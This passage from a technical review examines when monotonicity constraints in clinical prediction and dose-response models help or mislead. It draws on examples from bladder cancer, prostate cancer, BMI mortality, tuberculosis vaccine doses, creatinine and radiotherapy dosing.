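*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction precise. A model that ignores treatments started after the prediction estimates risk under the treatment habits in its training data. Its predictions apply only where similar patients are treated as often as they were in that data. The paper's example is QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but not those who started later, so its predictions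 are lower than the risk without statins. A doctor who mistakes them for untreated risk may prescribe statins to too few patients.

Good validation results do not remove this danger. *From algorithms to action* (2022) shows that a model can be accurate under past treatment habits and still harm patients when doctors use it to change those habits. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes how a harmful model can also appear accurate after adoption. If doctors withhold an effective treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients do badly, as the model predicted.

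A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk without treatment. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in* develops one way to estimate it when some patients in the data started treatment later. According to van Geloven and colleagues, such estimates depend on three assumptions. The researchers must have measured enough of the factors that influenced both treatment and outcome. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of going untreated. And a patient's outcome without treatment must be the same as it would be in a world where the treatment didn't exist. The bladder trial lacked a usable measure of treatment intensity. If nearly all pneumonia patients with asthma went to intensive care, there were few untreated ones from whom to estimate the risk.

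A monotonicity constraint requires none of these assumptions, but it doesn't estimate the untreated risk. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends that developers first state which treatment decision a model should support, then choose which risk to predict based on that decision. For the bladder model, that choice would determine whether the constraint on stage corrects the model or introduces an error.

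The required directions also depend on how patients were treated. The risk tables that Abbas and colleagues used predate long-term use of BCG, a treatment given into the bladder. Abbas and colleagues cite later work on patients who received BCG, which found that previous recurrences and the number of tumours predicted recurrence, while stage and grade predicted progression and death. Stage may therefore have little effect on recurrence under modern care, but a T1 tumour with a low predicted risk of recurrence could still progress and cause death.

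### Transfer between hospitals

If the reversed effects don't hold at hospitals that treat patients differently, the constrained model should do better at new hospitals. Abbas and colleagues tested this by leaving out one group of sites at a time, training on the others and predicting for the patients left out. The AUC was 0.721 both with and without the constraints. For the constrained model, it ranged from 0.529 to 0.825 across nine groups of sites.

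This is weak evidence against the safety argument. All the sites belonged to one British trial and may have treated patients in similar ways, so the test may not have included the situation in which the constraint should help. The advantage is still only a prediction, and testing it would require patients from a health system that treats T1 tumours or carcinoma in situ differently.

Removing traces of medical care from a model does not always help it transfer. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* trained networks on patients admitted to intensive care on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A network that also modelled the timing and choice of tests transferred better than networks that ignored this information.

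### How derived features bypass a constraint

The AUC may also have stayed the same because other features supplied the information that stage no longer could. Abbas and colleagues report that the model regained its accuracy from the 11 unconstrained features. Some of that information may be harmless, but a model can also use unconstrained features to restore the effect that the constraint was meant to remove.

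The simplest route is a feature computed from the constrained one. Suppose a model receives both the stage and a risk group $g$, which is 1 for Ta tumours and 2 for T1 tumours. It could learn

$$\text{log-odds} = 0.54 + 0 \times \text{stage} - 0.74\,g.$$

This model satisfies a constraint on stage and passes the direction test, because changing stage alone doesn't change its prediction. Yet it predicts 45% for every Ta patient and 28% for every T1 patient, which is the reversal the constraint was supposed to prevent. Abbas and colleagues therefore removed composite scores that include stage or carcinoma in situ. The alternatives are to constrain the composite too, or to recompute it whenever the test changes the stage. The same precaution applied to insulin doses and insulin on board.

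Features that are correlated with the constrained one are harder to find. In the GitHub discussion *Monotone models*, developers of a package for additive tree models report that boosted models tend to use correlated features to get around a constraint imposed during training. They suggest that training without the constraint and correcting the curve afterwards may be better. Caruana similarly advises keeping the suspect features, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then editing it. If developers delete asthma before training, the model may attribute its protective effect to chronic lung disease instead. Keeping asthma should put more of that effect in the asthma curve, where an editor can remove it.

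Editing a curve after training can leave part of the problem in place, because training can divide an effect between two closely correlated features, and correcting one curve doesn't change the other. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves would change if they added or removed correlated features and retrained. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) uses this effect to correct the model. It suggests adding a feature that is highly correlated with asthma, after which the retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. A record of specialist lung care might work, provided that doctors know it at the time of the prediction.

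### Prostate cancer: irregular curves in a large dataset

Some violations occur even with large samples. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used US records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer with surgery or radiotherapy. Their models predicted whether each man would be alive ten years later, and 74.9% of the men were.

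To choose the constraints, the researchers asked five clinicians how increasing each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features that a majority agreed on and discussed these with a clinical colleague. This left nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of stage, the blood level of PSA (a protein) and two measures of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

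An unconstrained XGBoost model trained on records from 68,345 men still broke these rules. Its average predicted survival moved up and down as stage or PSA rose, even at values with plenty of data. A neural network trained on the same records also violated the expected direction for stage, but its curve had a different shape. Adding the constraints to XGBoost removed the violations and left the AUC at 0.77.

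The researchers then varied the training data from 100 to 8,000 men, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constraints improved accuracy only with 100 or 200 men. With more data, the two models were equally accurate, although their predictions for individual men still differed. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that worse disease had to raise predicted survival, accuracy was significantly lower at every size.

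That last result suggests that the prostate records broadly support the clinicians' directions and most violations were local irregularities. Abbas and colleagues cite this study as another likely case of the treatment paradox, but Vallon and colleagues put more weight on noise and on underspecification, where many different models fit the same data equally well. A curve alone is often not enough to determine the cause. In the pneumonia data, predicted risk dropped for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues suspected overfitting, while *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests that patients who reach 100 may receive more aggressive care.

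Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the two models apart. Six clinicians each assessed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two SHAP charts, one per model, showing the five most important features, and chose the one they thought showed the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than guessing.

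Clinicians did choose the constrained model more often when the two charts differed more, with each extra unit of difference multiplying the odds by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians' preferences could help to train risk models. But the clinicians showed no overall preference, even though the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of models that differed a lot and many patients for whom the difference was large. Looking at explanations for individual patients is a poor substitute for testing the direction of a model's response.

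### Evidence from trees and from networks

Most of the clinical evidence on monotone risk models comes from boosted trees, not neural networks. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* (Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko, 2026) describes another example, an XGBoost warning system for acute kidney injury in intensive care. Its predicted risk cannot fall as creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) rises, and cannot rise as urine output increases. Trained on 51,833 intensive care stays, the model had an AUC of 0.88 in cross-validation, 0.84 for patients admitted in 2020 to 2022 and 0.82 at seven hospitals in another region.

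Those figures cover only the constrained model, so they do not show how much the constraints helped it transfer. The model also uses missing test results as a predictor, because doctors order some tests only when they are worried. A constraint on creatinine keeps predicted risk moving in one direction as the measured value rises, but it does not control how a missing test affects the prediction, and testing habits can differ between hospitals.

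Additive networks offer a neural counterpart to the pneumonia model. Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, present software that learns each feature's curve with a neural network. It first divides the feature into numbered bins, 32 at most by default. Without a constraint, the network's output for bin $i$ is $\hat f_j(i)$. For a curve that must rise, the software uses

$$o_j + \sum_{k \le i} \hat f_j(k)^2,$$

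where $o_j$ is a learned starting level. Each step up adds a square, so the curve never falls. A curve that must fall subtracts the squares.

They tested this by predicting hospital deaths among 36,639 patients. Predicted risk had to rise with age and fall as patients' eye opening and speech became more normal. The AUC was 0.8484 with the constraints and 0.8521 without them. The constraints may have lowered the AUC by less than this difference, because the unconstrained model also used five interactions between pairs of features, which the constrained one lacked. Such interactions would need their own constraints, since a term that combines age with temperature could make risk fall with age even if the separate age curve rises.

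Like trees, these networks are flat beyond the range of the data, and they can become flat within it. Each bin holds roughly the same number of patients, so with 32 bins the highest 3% of patients share one value. If a laboratory marker ranges from 1 to 50 but only 3% of patients exceed 10, the curve would have the same value at 11 and 50.

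## Patients and doses for which the imposed shape is false

In the pneumonia records, the treatment paradox made asthma look protective, and a monotonicity constraint could have corrected the mistake. In other cases, risk really does fall as a marker rises, or a treatment works less well at a higher dose. A built-in constraint that imposes the opposite direction holds just as strictly in these cases, so it guarantees an error.

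A short calculation gives the minimum size of that error. Suppose the true curve $g$ falls by $\Delta$ between a lower dose $u$ and a higher dose $u'$, while the model $f$ can never fall. Then

$$[f(u') - g(u')] + [g(u) - f(u)] = [f(u') - f(u)] + \Delta \ge \Delta.$$

The model's overestimate at $u'$ plus its underestimate at $u$ is at least $\Delta$, no matter how much data it is trained on. If the data include both doses, training divides the error between them and the fit is visibly poor. If the data stop at $u$, the model can fit them perfectly, but the whole error then falls on $u'$, where there are no outcomes to check the prediction against.

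### Body-mass index and the risk of death

Body-mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. *Body-mass index and all-cause mortality* (Global BMI Mortality Collaboration, 2016) combined 239 studies. Smoking and illness can lower weight, so the main analysis kept only the 3.95 million people who had never smoked, had no known chronic disease and survived the first five years of follow-up. The hazard ratio in the next table compares each BMI group's death rate with the rate at a BMI of 22.5 to 25. The last column shows an isotonic regression fit to these ratios, with each group weighted by its size.

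| BMI | Share of people | Hazard ratio | Best non-decreasing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18.5 | 2.9% | 1.51 | 1.04 |
| 18.5 to 20 | 5.8% | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| 20 to 22.5 | 21.2% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 22.5 to 25 | 27.2% | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 25 to 27.5 | 20.8% | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 27.5 to 30 | 10.9% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 30 to 35 | 8.4% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 35 to 40 | 2.0% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.8% | 2.76 | 2.76 |

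The monotone fit is exact above a BMI of 25 and off by only 0.04 between 20 and 25. Most of the error is in the predictions for underweight people, whose deaths would exceed the prediction by about 45%. They make up 3% of the total, so an average measure of accuracy would hardly change. But a screening programme that invited everyone with a predicted ratio above 1.15 would invite people with a BMI of 27.5 or more and nobody who was underweight, although underweight people die at a higher rate than people with a BMI of 30 to 35.

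The error can be larger in hospital patients. *Prognostic utility of serum albumin in underweight patients* studied people who had surgery to replace a heart valve and found a hazard ratio of 2.42 for underweight patients compared with those of normal weight (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 4.69). Each extra unit of BMI was associated with an 8% lower death rate, so a constraint that risk must rise with BMI would impose the wrong direction for much of this group.

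A clinic that treats only people with a BMI of 25 or more could never discover the problem from its own records, because they would all be consistent with the constraint. For a patient with a BMI of 17, the clinic's model could not predict a ratio above 1.07, the value it had learned for the lightest patients in its data.

*Body mass index and all cause mortality in HUNT and UK Biobank* examined whether low weight itself causes the extra deaths, using genetic variants that influence BMI and that illness cannot alter. Overall, it also found a J-shaped curve, with the lowest risk at a BMI of about 22 to 25. But its separate analyses by smoking status suggested a J shape only in people who had smoked, and a steadily rising risk in those who never had. The constraint might therefore hold for the effect of gaining weight in never-smokers but still be false for predicting which of them will die.

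### Vaccines that work less well at higher doses

H56:IC31 is an experimental tuberculosis vaccine that combines a protein, H56, with IC31, a substance that strengthens the immune response. Rhodes, Zelmer and colleagues (2016), in *The TB vaccine H56+IC31 dose-response curve is peaked not saturating*, vaccinated mice with a range of doses. Slides from TB MAC (2018), a consortium of tuberculosis modellers, give the two curves that they compared. One was a Hill curve, which levels off. The other was

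$$R(D) = B + S\,\frac{r^k}{\Gamma(k)}\,D^{k-1}e^{-rD},$$

where $D$ is the dose, $B$ is the response without the vaccine, and $S$, $r$ and $k$ set the curve's size and shape. If $k > 1$, it rises until $D = (k-1)/r$ and then falls. This peaked curve fitted the data better in every time period.

With a related vaccine, the immune response fell steeply at a higher dose. *Protection and Polyfunctional T Cells Induced by Ag85B-TB10.4/IC31® against Mycobacterium tuberculosis* reports that blood cells from vaccinated mice released more than 20,000 pg/ml of interferon-gamma, an immune signalling protein, at a dose of 1 µg and about 362 pg/ml at 15 µg. A monotone network that matched the data up to 1 µg would have to predict at least 20,000 pg/ml at 15 µg, more than 55 times the measured value. Given equal numbers of mice at these two doses, isotonic regression would assign both about 10,200 pg/ml,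 which is about half the measured value at 1 µg and 28 times the measured value at 15 µg.

The curve may be different in people. *Using vaccine Immunostimulation/Immunodynamic modelling methods to inform vaccine dose decision-making* (Rhodes, Guedj and colleagues, 2018) combined the mouse results with data from 18 people who had received 50 µg, and predicted that the best human dose of H56 lay between 0.8 and 8 µg. Rhodes and colleagues attributed this to high doses slowing the conversion of short-lived immune cells into long-lived memory cells. In mice, they estimated conversion rates of 0.23 per day at the lowest doses and 0.05 at the highest.

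*Dose Optimization of H56:IC31 Vaccine for Tuberculosis-Endemic Populations* (2019), a trial in 98 South African adults, found equivalent immune responses at all three doses tested (5, 15 and 50 µg). A flat curve satisfies monotonicity, so the constraint that was false in mice may hold for people over this range. The trial did not test doses below 5 µg, where the predicted peak could still lie. *Response Type and Host Species may be Sufficient to Predict Dose-Response Curve*, on vaccines carried by adenoviruses, found evidence for a peaked curve five times as often as for one that levels off. Its results did not support predicting the shape in one host species from the shape in another, so designers cannot safely copy the shape between species.

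An immune response is also only a stand-in for protection, and even a perfect curve for it would not have predicted the result of a later H56:IC31 trial. The vaccine did not appear to reduce recurrence among 831 adults who had completed most of their tuberculosis treatment, according to MIMS's *H56:IC31 vaccine of no help against TB recurrence* (2025).

The constraint matters for trials that try to stretch a scarce vaccine. In *Targeted randomization dose optimization trials enable fractional dosing of scarce drugs*, Boonstra, Tabarrok and Strohbehn (2023) designed a trial that starts at a dose known to work and looks for the smallest dose that keeps 80% of its effect. They assume that the response never falls with dose, which allows smaller and faster trials "provided the assumption is correct". They name the vaccine H56:IC31 as a possible exception, but all 32 dose-response curves in their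 simulations rise.

Suppose four increasing doses work in 50%, 80%, 60% and 40% of people. With groups of equal size, isotonic regression gives estimates of 50%, 60%, 60% and 60%. If we then pick the smallest dose with at least 80% of the top dose's estimated effect, or 48%, we would pick the first dose, even though the second works in 80% of people.

### Cancer drugs whose benefit levels off

Cancer researchers traditionally looked for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose with acceptable side effects. This approach makes sense if more drug always kills more of the tumour. A targeted drug blocks a particular molecule, and once it has blocked nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose may add side effects but no benefit. Mark Ratain of the University of Chicago, quoted in Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, blames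 the old approach partly on "a mistaken belief that more [drug] was better".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now recommends that companies identify an optimised dosage before applying for approval, in *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024). FDA's announcement (2024) warns that waiting until after approval could expose many patients to a dosage that is poorly tolerated or does not give the greatest benefit. The 2023 draft emphasised randomised comparisons of several dosages and, according to Pink Sheet's *No Excuses*, made no exception for drugs in expedited programmes. The final version does not cover cancer vaccines or cell and gene therapies, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization*.

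A benefit that levels off is still monotone, but imposing the constraint can bias a comparison of doses. Suppose a drug works in 40% of patients at each of three doses, and a trial with equal groups observes 42%, 36% and 43%. Isotonic regression changes these to 39%, 39% and 43%. The estimate for the highest dose can never be lower than the others, so chance differences can only favour that dose. An analysis of whether a lower dose works as well should therefore include an unconstrained estimate of benefit.

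A monotone constraint is usually more plausible for side effects than for benefit, and less dangerous when false. If toxicity actually fell at high doses, a monotone model would overstate it there and favour lower doses, whereas a false constraint on benefit pushes the recommended dose up.

### Creatinine in patients with little muscle

Muscle produces creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so its concentration in the blood settles at

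$$C = \frac{P}{K},$$

where $P$ is the amount produced per day and $K$ is the volume of blood that the kidneys clear per day. Doctors normally interpret a high concentration as a sign of poor kidney function. Someone who produces 12 mmol a day and clears 144 litres has a concentration of 83 µmol/L. A frail person who produces 5 mmol and clears 72 litres has half the kidney function but a concentration of only 69 µmol/L. If risk must rise with creatinine and the other inputs are equal, a model cannot give the frail person the higher risk.

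Groothof, Shehab and colleagues studied 8,437 Dutch and 5,033 American adults in *Creatinine, cystatin C, muscle mass, and mortality* (2024). When they left out other kidney markers, higher creatinine was associated with higher mortality, though only slightly in the Dutch group. When they accounted for cystatin C, a kidney marker that depends very little on muscle, higher creatinine was associated with lower mortality in both groups.

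The reversal occurs because a response curve varies one input while holding the others fixed. Among people with the same cystatin C, kidney function is similar, so the remaining differences in creatinine mostly reflect muscle, and people with more muscle tend to be healthier. Adding one input to a model can therefore make a correct constraint on another input false, even when the patients are the same, so a designer who adds cystatin C needs to reconsider the constraint on creatinine.

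In dialysis patients, whose kidneys barely work, creatinine mainly reflects muscle even without cystatin C in the model. *Changes in pre-haemodialysis serum creatinine levels over 2 years and long-term survival* found higher mortality in patients whose creatinine had fallen by at least 1 mg/dL than in those with stable levels, and lower mortality in those whose creatinine had risen by that much. Low creatinine can also indicate higher risk in intensive care. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* cites earlier work that linked death to creatinine below 30 µmol/L on admission.

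These studies concern death, so they do not show that the creatinine constraint in Hourani and colleagues' kidney injury model is false. But it could be misleading for frail patients, whose creatinine may look reassuring even when their kidney function is poor. A designer can train a separate model for dialysis patients. Muscle mass is harder to handle, because it varies continuously and many records do not include it.

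### Individual doses with and without the constraint

*Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) compared constrained and unconstrained random forests for choosing radiotherapy doses. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of patients. The data came from 182 people with liver cancer who received between 35.7 and 180 Gy to the tumour. Of these patients, 48 had liver toxicity, but only 11 had tumours that progressed within a year.

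The program chose the dose with the highest score,

$$U = 0.6 + 0.4\,p_{\text{control}} - 0.6\,p_{\text{toxicity}},$$

so it would accept two more percentage points of toxicity only for more than three points of tumour control. In the constrained forests, the software required every split on dose to give the higher doses at least as high a probability of control, or of toxicity. As described, this rule does not limit later splits in the way that XGBoost does, so it does not guarantee a monotone curve for every patient.

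Li and colleagues plotted the curves for three patients. Without the constraint, each patient's predicted tumour control fell at some points as the dose rose, which they considered biologically implausible. The constraint removed these dips. The recommended dose stayed about the same for two patients, because removing a dip changes the recommendation only if it changes which dose scores highest. The third patient's predicted toxicity exceeded 30% even at the lowest dose. For this patient, the recommended dose was the lowest one under a scoring rule with an extra penalty for toxicity above 30%, but higher under a rule that penalised departures from a standard dose.

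Across all 182 patients, the constraint's effect depended on the method. For a forest that predicted control and toxicity jointly, making the curves monotone after training shifted the median recommended dose somewhat. The researchers had no outcomes for doses patients did not receive, so they used simulations to test whether the constraint improved the choices. In the next table, 0% means no better than giving everyone the same dose, and 100% means as good as knowing the true curves.

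| Simulated patients | Random forest | Monotone random forest | Gaussian process, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 28% | 30% | 60% |
| Dose effect unrelated to patient features | 16% | 25% | 47% |
| Yes-or-no patient features | −28% | −2% | 17% |

The constraint helped a little in the main scenario and more in the others, but the type of model mattered more. The simulations could not show the harm done by a false constraint, because Li and colleagues discarded up to 40% of the generated patients so that neither benefit nor toxicity would fall with dose in those who remained.

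### Checking the constraint against data

The simplest check is to fit the model with and without the constraint and compare the results in each range of the input. In the BMI data, this would reveal the large error among underweight people, which the overall average hides. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) describes a method that makes this comparison easy, because it first fits unconstrained trees and then replaces each fitted curve with the nearest one that never falls. The distance between the two curves measures how much the constraint changed the fit. Lee's alternative method constrains the trees directly, so the comparison would require a second, unconstrained fit.

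A difference between the fits may be noise, and a statistical test can help to judge this. For a constraint that risk must rise, a simple version takes two groups with estimates $y_j$ at the lower input and $y_k$ at the higher one, and divides the drop by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{y_j - y_k}{\sqrt{s_j^2 + s_k^2}}.$$

A large positive value is evidence against the constraint. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from the underweight group to the group at 22.5 to 25 is about 15 standard errors, so chance cannot explain it. But nine groups give 36 such comparisons. If the true curve were flat, about two would appear significant at the 5% level by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold.

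Smaller datasets often have too few patients to show a violation. Among 1,000 people like those in the BMI analysis, about 29 would be underweight and three of those would die. If a drug works in 40 of 100 patients at one dose and 30 of 100 at a higher dose, the drop is only 1.5 standard errors. Failing to reject the constraint in such data is therefore weak evidence that the constraint is true.

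A test can also reject a constraint for the wrong reason. When the BMI researchers included smokers, people with known diseases and early deaths, overweight people had a hazard ratio of 0.95 compared with people of normal weight, a drop of about four standard errors. Without these groups, the ratio was 1.11. The test correctly detected the drop in the full data, but smoking and illness had probably caused it. No version of the test can check the constraint at doses above the highest one in the data.

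### Constraining less

A designer who doubts the constraint in one part of the range can impose it only elsewhere. For BMI, the model could be

$$f(u, z) = g(\min(u, 25),\, z) + h(\max(u, 25),\, z),$$

where $g$ is an ordinary network and $h$ is monotone in its first input. Above 25 the first term stays constant as BMI changes, so the curve cannot fall. Below 25 the second term stays constant, and the curve can take any shape. In a calibrated lattice, the designer would apply the inequalities only to the knots above 25.

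Choosing the boundary requires the same knowledge as choosing the constraint. The BMI analysis found the lowest risk at a BMI of 22 for people aged 35 to 49, 23 for those aged 50 to 69 and 24 for those aged 70 to 89, so a boundary of 25 suits all three groups. But *Associations of body size with all-cause and cause-specific mortality* found the lowest risk in healthy older men at 25 to 30, so for them even 25 may be too low. On the unconstrained side, the model also loses its protection against noise where data are scarce, and only 9% of the people in the BMI analysis had a BMI below 20.

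The alternative is to require a single peak or valley and let training find its position. Zhao and colleagues, whose networks outperformed convex ones at locating a maximum, build the curve from two simpler ones:

$$f(u) = p(c(u)).$$

The inner curve $c$ always increases. The outer curve $p$ increases for inputs below zero and decreases for inputs above zero, so $f$ peaks at the dose where $c(u) = 0$. Adding the output $r(z)$ of an unrestricted network to $c(u)$ lets the peak differ between patients, because it moves the peak to the dose where $c(u) = -r(z)$. Negating $f$ gives a single valley instead, and the valley for BMI could then lie at 22 for a younger patient and 24 for an older one.

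Such a network still needs data on both sides of the peak. If the mouse experiment had stopped at 1 µg, a peak at 1 µg would have fitted the data as well as one at 15 µg. If the true curve is flat, as it may be between 5 and 50 µg for H56:IC31 in people, noise determines where the network places the peak.

The weaker constraint also permits errors that monotonicity would exclude. If a designer required only that a glucose forecast have a single valley as insulin increases, the forecast could fall with the first few units and then rise with every further one.
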